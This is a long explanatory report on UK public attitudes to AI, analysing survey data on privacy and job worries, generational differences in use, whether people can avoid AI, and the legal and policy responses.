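In an ONS survey that asked about both privacy and jobs, 77% were worried about privacy and about one in three about jobs. Retired people may lower the jobs figure because they can't lose a job to AI, but privacy probably leads among younger adults too, since under half of those below 50 saw a risk to their job. The published results don't cover loss of control, so comparing fear of rogue AI with these worries means using different surveys.

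| Worry | Survey | Worried or concerned | Very worried or concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten humanity | YouGov | 75% | 29% |
| How businesses collect and use data | Which? | 71% | 26% |
| How businesses use AI in ways that affect consumers | Which? | 69% | 31% |
| Economic impact of job losses caused by AI | Policy Institute | 69% | 28% |
| AI replacing their own job (workers only) | Policy Institute | 38% | 16% |

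The first four results are very similar, even though their subjects range from customer data to the fate of humanity. When a pollster names a possible harm, about seven in ten people say they are concerned, almost regardless of what the harm is. Saying yes is easy, and answering "not at all concerned" about a threat to humanity might feel careless, so these questions are a poor way to rank people's fears.

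In April 2026, 41% of people in the Policy Institute survey agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI", far fewer than the 75% who were concerned about a threat to humanity from AI. Many of the 75% probably take the danger seriously without feeling frightened.

Women have a more negative view of AI than men, which may be more because they expect less good from it than because they fear more harm. In the ONS survey, 42% of women and 34% of men thought AI had more risks than benefits. Women were no more likely than men to expect any of the negative effects, but they were less likely to think AI would benefit them (31%, against 41% of men).

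### Do these fears make people use AI less?

Privacy was the top reason for limiting AI use in Deltapoll's survey, but far more people worry about privacy than limit their use because of it. YouGov found that such worries don't seem to stop people from using AI regularly. People can also respond by changing a setting or leaving out a name, without using AI any less.

Fear of losing their jobs could lead people to refuse to use AI or to learn to use it. Learning might be safer, because a worker who refuses doesn't stop her employer from adopting AI and may look less productive than her colleagues. In the Policy Institute survey, 25% of workers had done training on AI tools, while 21% had looked for work they thought AI was less likely to affect. Refusal might protect jobs if enough workers refused together, and 23% of employers named resistance from staff as a main barrier to wider use of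 AI. It is unclear from the survey whether those staff feared for their jobs or just disliked the software.

The best evidence on concern about rogue AI is that 72% want to approve what AI does for them. People can do this and still use a chatbot all day, so it limits what they let AI do more than how often they use it. Fear that AI threatens humanity gives an individual less reason to cut back, because one person writing her own emails won't do much to reduce that threat.

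The worry about losing skills, which dpa didn't mention, may matter more than either of these. In the Policy Institute survey, 37% of the public, and 41% of workers, had deliberately done a task without AI to maintain the skill themselves. The 37% is close to the 42% who told Deltapoll that they limit their use, though the two groups may overlap only partly, and the 37% includes anyone who did this even once. A chatbot with perfect privacy and no errors could still weaken the skills these people are trying to protect.

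## Why do the youngest adults both use AI most and limit it most?

Gen Z probably limit their AI use more than Boomers do mainly because they have more use to limit. It is harder to explain why they limit it more than Millennials, who use AI almost as much. Some young people, particularly students, also hold back because they fear that their university will accuse them of cheating or that they will forget how to think for themselves.

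### What the survey found by age and income

In Deltapoll's survey, Gen Z (people born from the late 1990s onwards) were more likely to use AI regularly than Millennials (born from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s) or Boomers (born from 1946 to 1964). They were also the most likely to limit their use. Roar News quotes the full report as finding that "even for the youngest cohort, Gen Z, a majority are worried about risk". The word "even" suggests that older people may be at least as worried. Millennials were the least uncomfortable with AI.

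Deltapoll asked people to choose words for their feelings about AI. According to King's College London, Gen Z and Millennials described themselves as "confident" and "excited", while Boomers were more likely to feel "angry" and "nervous". Neither published summary gives percentages by age, so these differences could be large or small. For example, if 12% of Boomers and 6% of Gen Z chose "angry", Boomers would be twice as likely to choose it, even though 88% of them didn't.

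Confidence and worry may also be about different things. A trainee accountant can be confident that she knows how to use a chatbot and nervous about what chatbots will do to accountancy. So Gen Z's confidence doesn't contradict the finding that most of them are worried about risk.

The ONS survey from the same month found no difference between age groups in the share who think AI has more risks than benefits. The groups did differ in how much they used AI and how much good they expected from it.

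| | 16–29 | 30–49 | 50–69 | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had not knowingly used AI in the past 12 months | 20% | 18% | 39% | 66% |
| Had used AI for work or education | 63% | 60% | 27% | 3% |
| Agree that AI will benefit them | 47% | 45% | 28% | 16% |
| Think AI could not affect their life negatively | 5% | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| Would trust AI with customer service | 33% | 33% | 25% | 14% |
| Would trust AI with medical diagnoses and treatment decisions | 13% | 17% | 21% | 29% |

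The oldest adults are the least likely to expect any benefit from AI. But they are the most likely to think it can't harm them, and more than twice as likely as the youngest to trust it with medical decisions. If many Boomers are angry about AI, it may be over particular uses, such as a bank replacing its phone line with a chatbot.

Roar News also reports that people from higher-income backgrounds were the most likely to embrace AI. Many well-paid jobs involve writing and analysis that chatbots can help with. The Tony Blair Institute found that workers' confidence in their AI skills had recently grown, mostly among those on higher incomes.

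The gap exists before people start their careers. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), a report for the Higher Education Policy Institute, found that 59% of students from professional, managerial and other white-collar households had used AI to generate text. So had 51% of students from households where the main earner did manual work or was unemployed. Cost can't fully explain the gap, since anyone can use a free version of ChatGPT.

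Income doesn't explain why Gen Z use AI so much, because people in their twenties usually earn less than people in their forties. Income might help explain why Millennials are the most comfortable with AI, since many are now well into office careers.

### How certain are the differences between generations?

Gen Z make up a little under a fifth of UK adults, so Deltapoll probably interviewed between 300 and 400 of them. A sample of 300 would give the Gen Z figures a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points.

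Comparing two generations is even less certain, because chance affects both figures. If Deltapoll interviewed 300 people from Gen Z and 500 Millennials, and about 42% of each group limited their use, the margin of error for the difference would be about 7 points, and weighting could widen it. If 46% of Gen Z and 41% of Millennials said they limit their use, chance could easily explain the gap.

Even if the four generations did not really differ, Gen Z would come first about one time in four by chance. Other surveys also find that young adults use AI a lot. The finding that they are the most likely to limit it depends mostly on Deltapoll, so the size of their lead matters.

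### Do Gen Z limit AI more because they use it more?

A 25-year-old whose email, search engine and essay software all offer AI has to decide many times a day whether to use it, while someone who never uses AI and is never offered it has little to limit.

The youngest adults could look far more cautious than the oldest simply because more of them use AI, even if users of all ages were equally cautious. Suppose that half of AI users in every age group limit their use and that no non-users say they do. Based on the ONS figures for AI use, 40% of people aged 16 to 29 would then limit their use, along with 41% of those aged 30 to 49, about 31% of those aged 50 to 69, and 17% of those aged 70 or over.

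Unlike this calculation, another set of figures puts the youngest group ahead of the next one. *AI Adoption in the UK* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Space & Time, reports a late-2025 survey in which 84% of Gen Z internet users had used AI in the past month, compared with 76% of Millennials, 63% of Gen X (the generation between Millennials and Boomers) and 37% of Boomers. If half of the AI users in each generation limited their use, that would be 42% of Gen Z and 38% of Millennials. Deltapoll's sample is too small to detect a gap of that size reliably.

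The survey by the Policy Institute at King's College London provides some evidence of the same effect. In it, 55% of students had deliberately done a task without AI to maintain the skill, compared with 41% of workers. But about 90% of the students used AI for their studies, while only 69% of the workers used it for their jobs. If everyone who did this was an AI user, they made up 61% of student users and 59% of worker users, a gap of 2 points instead of 14. This is only a rough check, because some non-users probably said yes too.

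Deltapoll could settle the matter by dividing each generation by how often people use AI and reporting how many in each group limit their use. The table shows two possible results, using invented numbers. In both, 48% of Gen Z and 33% of Boomers limit their use. Daily users make up 40% of Gen Z and 10% of Boomers, while people who rarely or never use AI make up 20% of Gen Z and 60% of Boomers.

| How often they use AI | Gen Z, if only use matters | Boomers, if only use matters | Gen Z, if only age matters | Boomers, if only age matters |
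|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 60% | 60% | 48% | 33% |
| Sometimes | 50% | 50% | 48% | 33% |
| Rarely or never | 20% | 20% | 48% | 33% |
| Everyone | 48% | 33% | 48% | 33% |

Use and age probably both matter. If only use mattered, a Boomer who uses AI daily would be just as likely to limit it as a daily user from Gen Z, whereas if only age mattered, Gen Z would be more cautious at every level of use.

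Deltapoll would need a larger sample to fill in such a table well. If it reached 120 Gen Z daily users, their figure would have a margin of error of about 9 points, and there may be even fewer Boomers who use AI daily. But even a simpler table would help, showing how many people limit their AI use by how often they use it, with all ages combined.

### Do people like AI more as they get to know it?

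Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote the King's report, argues that the survey contradicts what technology companies often assume, that the people most familiar with a product will like it most. His reasons are that people are becoming more concerned about AI over time and that even those who use it most are ambivalent.

The first reason is weak on its own. The UK government reported in its 2023 tracker that the public was becoming more pessimistic about AI as its experience of AI grew. But a national trend can't show that the same people gained experience and became pessimistic. Suppose 30 people in a town of 100 start using AI and love it, while 35 others never use it and become alarmed by news coverage of it. Use and concern would both rise, even though nobody who uses AI is worried.

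The Tony Blair Institute's survey of 3,727 UK adults, from May and June 2025, seems to contradict Stilgoe. Among the 1,868 in work, 26% of those who used generative AI for their job at least weekly saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56% of those who had not used it in the past year. The difference isn't just because users are younger or better educated. The institute used a regression, which in effect compares people of similar age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity, and found that weekly users were still 20% more likely than others to see AI as an opportunity for society.

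Workers who were confident in their AI skills were also more optimistic. Of these workers, 66% expected AI to help with parts of their job over the next 12 months while leaving their main responsibilities intact, compared with 45% of less confident workers.

The gap between 66% and 45% is only limited evidence about approval. Few of the less confident workers expected disaster, since 31% thought AI wouldn't affect their job at all and one in ten didn't know. The answers were also predictions. A copywriter may expect AI to draft half of her work next year and hate the idea, while a gardener may like AI but expect no help from it.

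Stilgoe's claim that heavy users are ambivalent is compatible with these results, because a weekly user who thinks AI is about equally a risk and an opportunity is one of the 74% who didn't call it a risk. His other claim, that the people most familiar with AI don't like it most, is harder to reconcile with the results, because regular users in 2025 had a more favourable view on average. Comparing Deltapoll's results for daily users and non-users would be much more useful than comparing generations, because the critics in a generation that uses AI heavily could still be the people who don't use it.

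Even if users like AI more, using it may not be the reason. People who like AI are more likely to try it, and those who distrust it may stop early, leaving mostly satisfied users. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that the link could run in both directions and warns against treating its results as evidence of cause and effect. A better test would be to pick some non-users at random, give them training and access to a good chatbot, and compare their views with those of the other non-users six months later.

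The Tony Blair Institute also found a large age gap. Only 16% of people aged 16 to 24 saw AI mainly as a risk, compared with 41% of those aged 65 to 74. The Institute suggested that the public might become more accepting as these younger people grow older. The ONS found no such gap a year later, but it asked about risks and benefits in general, whereas the Institute apparently asked about risks to the respondents themselves. People may think AI is good for them but bad for the country.

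Young people's views may also have worsened since then, as they have in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024. The rise among all adults was smaller, from 64% to 71%.

Young American adults also combine heavy use of AI with a negative view of it. YPulse's *Even though Gen Z is most worried about AI, they've used chatbots* (2026), which draws on Pew's data, reports that 66% of people aged 18 to 29 have used a chatbot, more than in any other age group. Yet 48% of them expect AI to affect society negatively, compared with 40% of all adults. Because the two figures for young adults add up to 114%, at least 14% of them must have used a chatbot and still expect AI to harm society, and the true share is probably much higher.

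### Why do students hold back?

Students are a good test of what heavy users think, because almost all of them use AI. Stephenson and Armstrong report that in a December 2025 survey of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, 95% used AI in some way and 94% had used it for assessed work. About half (49%) said AI had improved their student experience, 16% said it had made it worse, and 35% saw no significant effect.

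Many students use AI for some tasks but not others. While 61% had asked AI to explain a concept, only 12% had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work. A student can use AI heavily and still limit her use, for example by asking a chatbot about every lecture but writing all her own essays.

The survey also asked what makes students less likely to use AI for their studies.

| Reason | 2025 | 2026 report |
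|---|---|---|
| Their university might accuse them of cheating | 53% | 42% |
| False results | 51% | 35% |
| Biased results | 37% | 32% |
| Environmental impact | 15% | 23% |
| Their university discourages or bans AI | 31% | 21% |
| They learn more without AI | 18% | 20% |
| Too little protection for their data privacy | 23% | 18% |
| Nothing: they are fully comfortable using AI | 4% | 5% |

Only one student in 20 was fully comfortable, so the great majority use AI despite having some reason not to. Most of the fears have eased, perhaps because the tools make fewer mistakes and more universities allow them, but concern about the environment has clearly grown. Privacy was the top reason in Deltapoll's survey but came well down the students' list. However, Deltapoll's answer was broader because it also included security and compliance.

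Students who avoid AI can still be accused of cheating. One respondent had never used AI to write an assignment but worried constantly that detection software would flag their work. Another said they avoided certain words in essays for the same reason. This fear can't explain much of Gen Z's overall caution, though, because most adults in that generation are not at university.

The fear of losing skills applies more widely. "I'm not using my brain at all," one student wrote. In the Policy Institute survey, 46% of female students said AI was worsening their ability to think for themselves, and 26% said it was improving it. Among male students, the figures were 28% and 41%. Nearly all the students in both groups use AI, so familiarity alone can't explain the difference.

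Young people who are confident in their ability to use AI may still have good reason to practise without it. Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Some worked alone, some had feedback from lecturers, some had help from an AI tool, and some had both. Students with both did best, while those with only the AI tool did worst and were the most confident. The experiment tested one tool on one kind of task, but its result is a reason not to treat Gen Z's confidence as proof of skill.

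In the United States, young people seem to be growing less enthusiastic about AI but are still using it. The Walton Family Foundation and Gallup (2026) found that 56% of Gen Z agreed that AI helps them work faster, down 10 points in a year, and 46% that it helps them learn faster, down 7 points. Among those with jobs, 48% thought the risks of AI in the workplace outweighed the benefits, and 15% thought the opposite. According to Gizmodo's *Gen Z’s Use of AI Is Plateauing*, even young people who use AI daily have grown more sceptical, while use among Gen Z as a whole was about the same as in 2025.

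## Can people in the UK avoid AI if they want to?

People in the UK can avoid using most AI tools, such as ChatGPT, but they can't avoid all exposure to AI. They have much less control over whether a bank uses AI to check payments or an employer uses it to score job applications, and they often don't know when this happens. UK law helps them find out about some of these uses and challenge some of the results, but it gives them no general right to refuse AI.

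### What does the 70% measure?

King's College London reported that 70% of Deltapoll's respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. Neither published summary separates "difficult" from "impossible". The split matters because better settings and clearer notices might satisfy people who answered "difficult", while many who answered "impossible" may have stopped looking for the settings that already exist.

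Devlin (2026) quotes a respondent in *Down with AI doom*, a New Humanist article, who saw a "vast difference" between no longer using AI and no longer being exposed to it. A person's use of AI depends mostly on their own actions, while their exposure also depends on companies, employers, doctors and friends. So the 42% who limit their use may include many people who feel unable to avoid exposure.

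Some people doubt they can even stop using AI. In a comment that Roar News published, the respondent who uses AI every day but wishes it did not exist wrote, "I don't think we can get away without using it now."

The 70% figure measures what people believe, and they could be wrong in either direction. Someone may think she can't avoid the assistant on her phone because she has never found the setting that turns it off. Someone else may believe AI is easy to avoid because he is thinking only of chatbots and doesn't know that his insurer used an AI model to set his premium.

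Many of the 70% who expect avoiding AI to be hard may also have no wish to avoid it. In the April survey by the Policy Institute at King's College London, 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies. If both figures are about right, at least 18% of adults would like to avoid AI and expect to find it hard (48 + 70 − 100). The true share is probably much higher, because people who want to avoid AI are more likely to have noticed how hard it is.

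### How far can someone get in a day?

An office worker who tries to avoid AI for a day could still encounter it when she searches Google for how to descale a kettle. Above the links, she may find an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes these summaries as a core feature that users cannot turn off. After searching, she can select the "Web" filter to see only text links.

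*You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search* (Corbett, 2026) recommends two workarounds that make this less tedious, and an academic writing in CNA's *I don't want AI in my online search* (2026) says that disabling the AI answers is technically possible. Both can be right, because Google has no off switch for the summaries but a user can still hide them, for example by setting her browser to open the Web filter automatically.

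Even large institutions have struggled to get Google Search without AI. Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, cites a New York Times report that Google was threatening to withdraw Search from schools that banned AI. Google replied that it was giving schools "more choice, not less", and that its AI would guide pupils through problems instead of giving them quick answers. Tangermann, a fierce critic of the policy, argues that Google could provide an AI-free version trivially easily, which is probably true because its Web filter is already close to one.

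Google has given people more control over their data than over what they see. Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) announced a setting that lets people keep their Search, Maps and Shopping history while opting out of AI training. According to McNeal's *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training* (2026), the setting covers only future activity and will reach users worldwide over the coming months. It won't remove AI summaries from search results.

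Newspapers now have more say over Google's AI Overviews than their readers do. Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google in June 2026 to let publishers opt out of the summaries without losing their search ranking. People searching for newspaper articles still have to scroll past the summaries.

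The CMA (2026) has proposed requiring Google to offer ordinary users a choice of search services when they first use an Android phone or open the Chrome browser, and to prompt them again every year. The list could include AI assistants, so some people would probably get more AI in their searches. Others could switch to a search engine that lets them turn AI answers off, such as DuckDuckGo. The CMA hoped to decide by the end of 2026, and in late October it was still analysing the responses to its consultation (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026).

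The office worker can avoid AI more easily on a phone or in software, at least in principle. In 2025, iPhone owners could turn off Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, with one switch, and people with personal Microsoft subscriptions could turn off the Copilot assistant in Word by clearing a box. But companies often move or rename such settings, and an update can add a new assistant with its own switch. Some older kinds of AI are also hard to do without, such as the filters that keep junk out of email.

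At work, employers decide whether their staff have to use AI. Employees generally have to follow reasonable instructions, so refusing to use an AI tool could lead to disciplinary action. Even if a manager leaves the choice to an employee, a colleague may send her a report drafted by a chatbot, or turn on an AI note-taker in a meeting. She can ask the colleague to turn it off, but the colleague may say no.

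A customer who contacts her broadband company about a bill may get a chatbot. She can ask for a person or try the phone, but UK law gives customers no general right to human service, so this works only if the company still has staff to answer. A disabled customer who can't use the chatbot is in a stronger position, because the Equality Act 2010 requires businesses in Great Britain to make reasonable adjustments.

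She has her clearest choice of the day at her GP appointment. Some surgeries use AI that transcribes the consultation and drafts the medical notes for the doctor to check. She can ask the doctor to switch it off and type the notes as before. She loses very little by refusing, though a patient who feels ill and dependent on the doctor may not like to ask. Her refusal covers only the note-taking, and other software may have sorted her appointment request by urgency before she spoke to anyone.

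In the evening she applies for a job online. If the employer uses software to rank applications, she will probably have no other way to apply, so she can only avoid the AI by giving up her chance at the job.

### What does UK law give her?

Data protection law applies when an organisation uses someone's personal data, and three of the rights it contains bear on AI.

| Right | What she can expect | Where it stops |
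|---|---|---|
| To be told | The organisation explains why it uses her data, and gives meaningful information about how it makes significant decisions automatically | The explanation may sit deep in a privacy notice, and the right doesn't cover AI that uses no data about her |
| To object | The organisation stops using her data for direct marketing, and for some other purposes | For those other purposes, it can continue if it shows compelling reasons; the right doesn't apply at all if it needs the data for a contract or a legal duty |
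| To contest automated decisions | She can comment on a decision, challenge it and get a person to intervene | It covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that involved no meaningful human judgement |

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions. Previously, an organisation could make a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement only if the decision was necessary for a contract with that person, another law authorised it, or the person had explicitly agreed. Since the change took effect in February 2026, organisations can make most such decisions as long as they have a lawful reason to use the data and provide the safeguards in the last row of the table. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnicity. In most cases, people now have less protection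 before an automated decision is made and must rely on challenging it afterwards.

The job application shows the limits of these rights. Suppose 400 people apply, and the employer's software scores each application and rejects the lowest 380, including hers, without anyone looking at them. She can ask how the software reached the decision, make her case and have a person reconsider it.

Now suppose a recruiter opens each of the 380 applications, glances at the score and the CV for half a minute, and clicks "reject". If that counts as meaningful involvement, the applicant loses the right to contest the decision as an automated one, even if the recruiter agreed with the software every time. It wouldn't count if the recruiter had no power to disagree or clicked without thinking, but the applicant would struggle to prove this from outside. Reviewing all 380 applications this way would take only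 about three hours, so an employer could avoid the extra duties with little effort.

In either case, the rules on automated decisions don't let her insist that a person read her application from the start. She could try objecting to the use of her data, but the employer might have compelling reasons to continue, or might rely on a legal basis that the right to object doesn't cover. Even if she gets a human review, the reviewer may also reject her.

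Data protection law also does little to help people recognise AI-generated articles and pictures, since these often contain no data about the person looking at them. *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that young people at seven government events asked for labels on AI-generated content more often than for anything else. Illingworth found no mention of labelling in the government's response. Without labels, people trying to avoid AI-written news can't be sure they are avoiding it.

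### What would meaningful consent involve?

Devlin and colleagues argue that the 70% figure is a reason to question whether people can meaningfully consent to AI, because agreement means little unless a person could have refused. If most people can't realistically avoid AI, their exposure to it doesn't show that they accept it.

In her comments on the report, Devlin asked for people to have a say in when organisations use AI, in the way it deals with them, and in how to opt out "where it matters". For the GP's note-taker, this could mean that a patient can allow it during a visit about a sore throat but not during a conversation about her marriage. She could also let it draft the notes but not suggest a diagnosis, or refuse it altogether without waiting longer for an appointment.

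This goes well beyond existing law, under which consent is only one of several lawful reasons for using personal data. Organisations often rely on others, such as a contract or their own "legitimate interests". Many people may not realise this, and some of the 77% who told the ONS they feared the use of their data without consent were probably worried about legal practices.

People never agreed to most of the technology around them, including the computers that time traffic lights, and few mind. Devlin's phrase "where it matters" suggests that she doesn't want people to have to consent to every spam filter, but she doesn't specify who decides what matters. A company will often think its own product matters less than its users think it does.

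Her New Humanist article is about a broader problem, the feeling that AI's spread is inevitable. She criticises *technological determinism*, the idea that technology arrives and society then adapts to it, because it hides the people who make the decisions and the power they have. Google Search supports her case, because its use of AI has depended on decisions by Google and a regulator. Google chose to add AI Overviews without an off switch, and it let publishers opt out after the regulator intervened.

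Believing that AI is unavoidable can also make it harder to avoid. People who think refusing is pointless won't look for the Web filter or ask the doctor to type, and companies may take their silence for approval.

Devlin is less convincing on how much ordinary people can do about it. She points to copyright lawsuits, protests against data centres and letters to MPs, and urges people to use their power as consumers. Euronews (2026) reports that QuitGPT, a proposed boycott of ChatGPT, surged in popularity after OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War in February. But the office worker can't change her score by cancelling her own AI subscriptions, because the screening software's customer is the employer, which may be very happy with the product.

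### Would opting out always work?

Some uses of AI would fail if people could opt out. Banks, for instance, use software to find accounts that criminals use to move stolen money. In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 such accounts and its software finds 800 of them, or 80%. The bank then lets customers opt out of the checks. A few honest customers do so on principle, but criminals have much more to gain, and they opt out with 700 of their accounts. The software still finds 80% of the remaining 300, but that is only 240 accounts. Some people lose their savings as a result, though they never agreed to take that risk.

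A false alarm in a fraud check can freeze a customer's account on the day the rent is due. A quick review by someone who can unfreeze the account would help an honest customer more than an opt-out would, and it would keep the checks in place for everyone else. The right to contest automated decisions works roughly this way, although a review that takes three weeks would come too late for the rent.

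Asking for consent more often could also make it less meaningful. If every company had to ask before using AI, most people would soon click "accept" without reading, as they do with cookie banners. Reading six notices a day, at five minutes each, would take more than 180 hours a year. Careful reading wouldn't help much if the only alternative to accepting were to go without a bank account. Consent at work means little for a similar reason, because few employees feel free to refuse their boss.

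Better defaults would avoid some of these problems. If an assistant in Word stayed off until the user turned it on, people who never read notices would avoid it without effort. However, some people would never discover a tool they would have liked. Defaults also do little about AI that organisations use on people, such as the screening software, because applicants have no settings to change.

Limits that apply to everyone could protect people in those cases. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues in *AI and the Public Sector*, a policy paper for the campaign group Open Rights Group, that individuals should not have to spot and challenge harmful systems themselves. The paper concerns public services, where people usually can't switch to another provider. Public bodies have signed more than 1,500 contracts for AI, worth a reported £3.35 billion.

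One of the paper's proposals is to authorise AI systems only for specified uses. For example, a council that bought software to sort repair requests would need new approval before using it to predict which tenants will fall behind with their rent. Tenants would have this protection even if they had never heard of the software. If the council instead needed each tenant's consent, it would have to explain the new use to all of them, and those who most feared losing their homes might be the least willing to refuse.

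Mackenzie-Gray Scott also sorts public services by how much the task varies and whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights. The second criterion is one possible way to decide where opting out matters. If software puts a request to fix a dripping tap in the wrong queue, the council can easily correct the mistake, but a family wrongly refused benefits may go hungry before anyone corrects the decision.

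Rules that limit AI for everyone can't completely replace individual choice, because they reflect what the authorities or the majority find acceptable. If most patients are happy with AI note-taking, the rules will probably allow it, and a patient who objects will still need a way to refuse. If she does, the doctor has to spend a few minutes typing. But when a criminal opts out of a bank's fraud checks, other people lose their money, so it makes sense to let patients refuse but not bank customers.

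## What should be done about public resistance to AI?

The UK government wants the country to adopt AI faster than any other member of the G7 group of large advanced economies, so it has reason to care that many people are reluctant to use AI. Think tanks, researchers and business groups have proposed responses ranging from a voluntary code to binding laws and a public share of the profits. Most people want stronger laws, but there is little evidence that these or the other proposals would make people trust or use AI more.

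### What is the government doing?

On 8 June 2026, four days before Deltapoll's interviews began, the government announced a package of measures at an "AI Adoption Summit". techUK, the technology industry's trade body, gives the main sums in its analysis, *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026).

| Measure | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Hardware Plan | Over £1.1 billion | A supercomputer due in 2030 (£750 million), chip development, skills and start-ups |
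| TechFirst | £200 million | Includes AI and technology training for 400,000 young people in the most disadvantaged schools |
| BridgeAI | £100 million | Helping businesses in priority industries use AI |
| Early Careers Jobs Alliance | £20 million | Employers, unions and young people work out what AI means for entry-level jobs |
| Spärck AI Scholarships | £4 million | More scholarships |

The hardware plan gets about 55 times as much money as the alliance on entry-level jobs, though building supercomputers also costs more than running an alliance. The government also set up an AI Economics Institute to measure AI's effects on jobs and productivity. It created a prize for employers whose use of AI benefits their workers, but none of the measures techUK lists gives people a new way to refuse AI.

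It is unclear how much public resistance threatens the G7 target. Independent "AI champions" wrote adoption plans for six industries, and the shared obstacles were a lack of skills, weak leadership, uncertainty about rules and testing, poor access to data, and difficulty turning trials into everyday use. Public resistance wasn't one of them, although the life sciences plan stressed public trust. Even if an insurer's staff and customers all support AI, the company may be unable to use it because its records are in a format AI tools can't read.

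Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. A new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office now directs AI strategy and leads adoption across the public sector, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

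The target largely survived the change of government. In August, Narayan said the UK would be the "leading" adopter in the G7, whereas the June target was to be the "fastest". A country where few businesses use AI could be the fastest adopter for years while catching up, but never become the leading one.

By autumn, ministers were talking more about danger. In a September letter to the chair of a committee of MPs, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A week later he was seeking a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

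On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government would use advanced AI to strengthen its own cyber defences, create a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and consider changing a cybersecurity bill to protect essential services better. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office.

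These measures may well be sensible, but they have little to do with the reasons people gave Deltapoll for limiting their use of AI. For example, a team that responds to rogue AI agents won't reassure someone who wants to know what a chatbot company does with her messages.

### Are people wrong to resist?

The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) treats the backlash mainly as a sign that people doubt their governments. In its polling, 45% of UK adults saw AI as a risk to society and 16% as an opportunity. The institute accepts that many worries are legitimate, but argues that no single country can stop AI and that countries that hold back will fall further and further behind. It wants governments to prepare workers for change, build up independent testing of AI, and quickly improve a few public services that people use often. It opposes "blunt" measures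 such as bans on new data centres.

The institute's main warning is the example of nuclear power. It argues that public anxiety and hasty political decisions held the industry back for decades after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. High building costs also did much to hold it back. The accidents came before the anxiety, so the example supports strict safety rules at least as well as it supports confident leadership.

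The CBI, which represents British businesses, sees a more practical problem. Its *UK must accelerate trusted AI adoption to drive growth* (2026) presents a report, written with the consultancy Oliver Wyman, that describes an "execution divide" between companies that use AI widely and those stuck in trials. Among the leaders, 49% said AI had met or exceeded their expected financial return, compared with 15% of the laggards. The CBI thinks trust and skills would help the laggards catch up. Poor returns could also be why the laggards use less AI, since a company whose first trial loses money has a good reason not to start a second.

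The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and data, regards public caution as a reasonable response to weak protection. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, argues that AI should be "safe before sale". Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Eighteen months after it won the election, it had not proposed a bill, and the then technology secretary had ruled out a single all-encompassing one. Kate Devlin, who wants people to have real choices about AI, also takes the worries seriously, and addressed her comments on the Deltapoll results to employers and technology companies.

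The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning think tank, puts more weight on who benefits from AI. Powell and Jung (2026), in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, argue that people will accept the risks of AI only if they can see what AI is for. They found 85% of AI applications aim at general improvements to business processes and only 15% at specific problems in specific sectors. They want the government to steer AI towards public benefits, an approach they call "AI directionism", and to share the profits. In an IPPR statement (2026), Powell added that people are worried "for good reason".

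Suppose a call centre brings in an AI system that can handle most calls, and an operator objects. If she wrongly thinks the system gives callers bad answers, a demonstration might change her mind. If she worries that it leaks callers' details, an independent test could settle the question. But if she expects to lose her job while the owners keep the savings, neither will help. She isn't making a mistake, because a system that works perfectly and leaks nothing is worse for her than a bad one.

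Because all three kinds of objection exist, a fall in the share of people who limit their use of AI, from 42%, wouldn't necessarily be good. It would be good if the cause were companies protecting people's data better. But if companies had only advertised better, people who had been careful would now be taking a risk they used to avoid.

### Do rules slow adoption down?

The Tony Blair Institute fears that restrictions will slow AI down, while Parker argues that the lack of rules is already doing so. She cites a study in which a large majority of GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. Many police forces have also held back from using new biometric technology because the law is unclear, and major insurers want to exclude AI risks from the policies they sell to companies.

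Her examples involve professionals who could get into trouble if something goes wrong. Under a clear law, a GP would know who is responsible when an AI tool gets a diagnosis wrong. A marketing agency that already uses chatbots all day might benefit less, since new rules could mostly mean extra forms. So rules may speed up adoption in medicine and policing and slow it down elsewhere. techUK says its members want "regulatory clarity rather than new AI-specific regulation", which suggests they expect new rules to slow adoption more than speed it up.

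Almost everyone in this debate supports *AI assurance*, which means testing and auditing AI systems and publishing evidence that they work as they should, but they disagree about whether it should be compulsory. Powell and Jung suggest that the law should require independent experts to audit high-risk products. A consortium the government launched in June will start with a voluntary code of ethics for the people who do the testing, and the CBI wants a voluntary code and public pledge for businesses that use AI.

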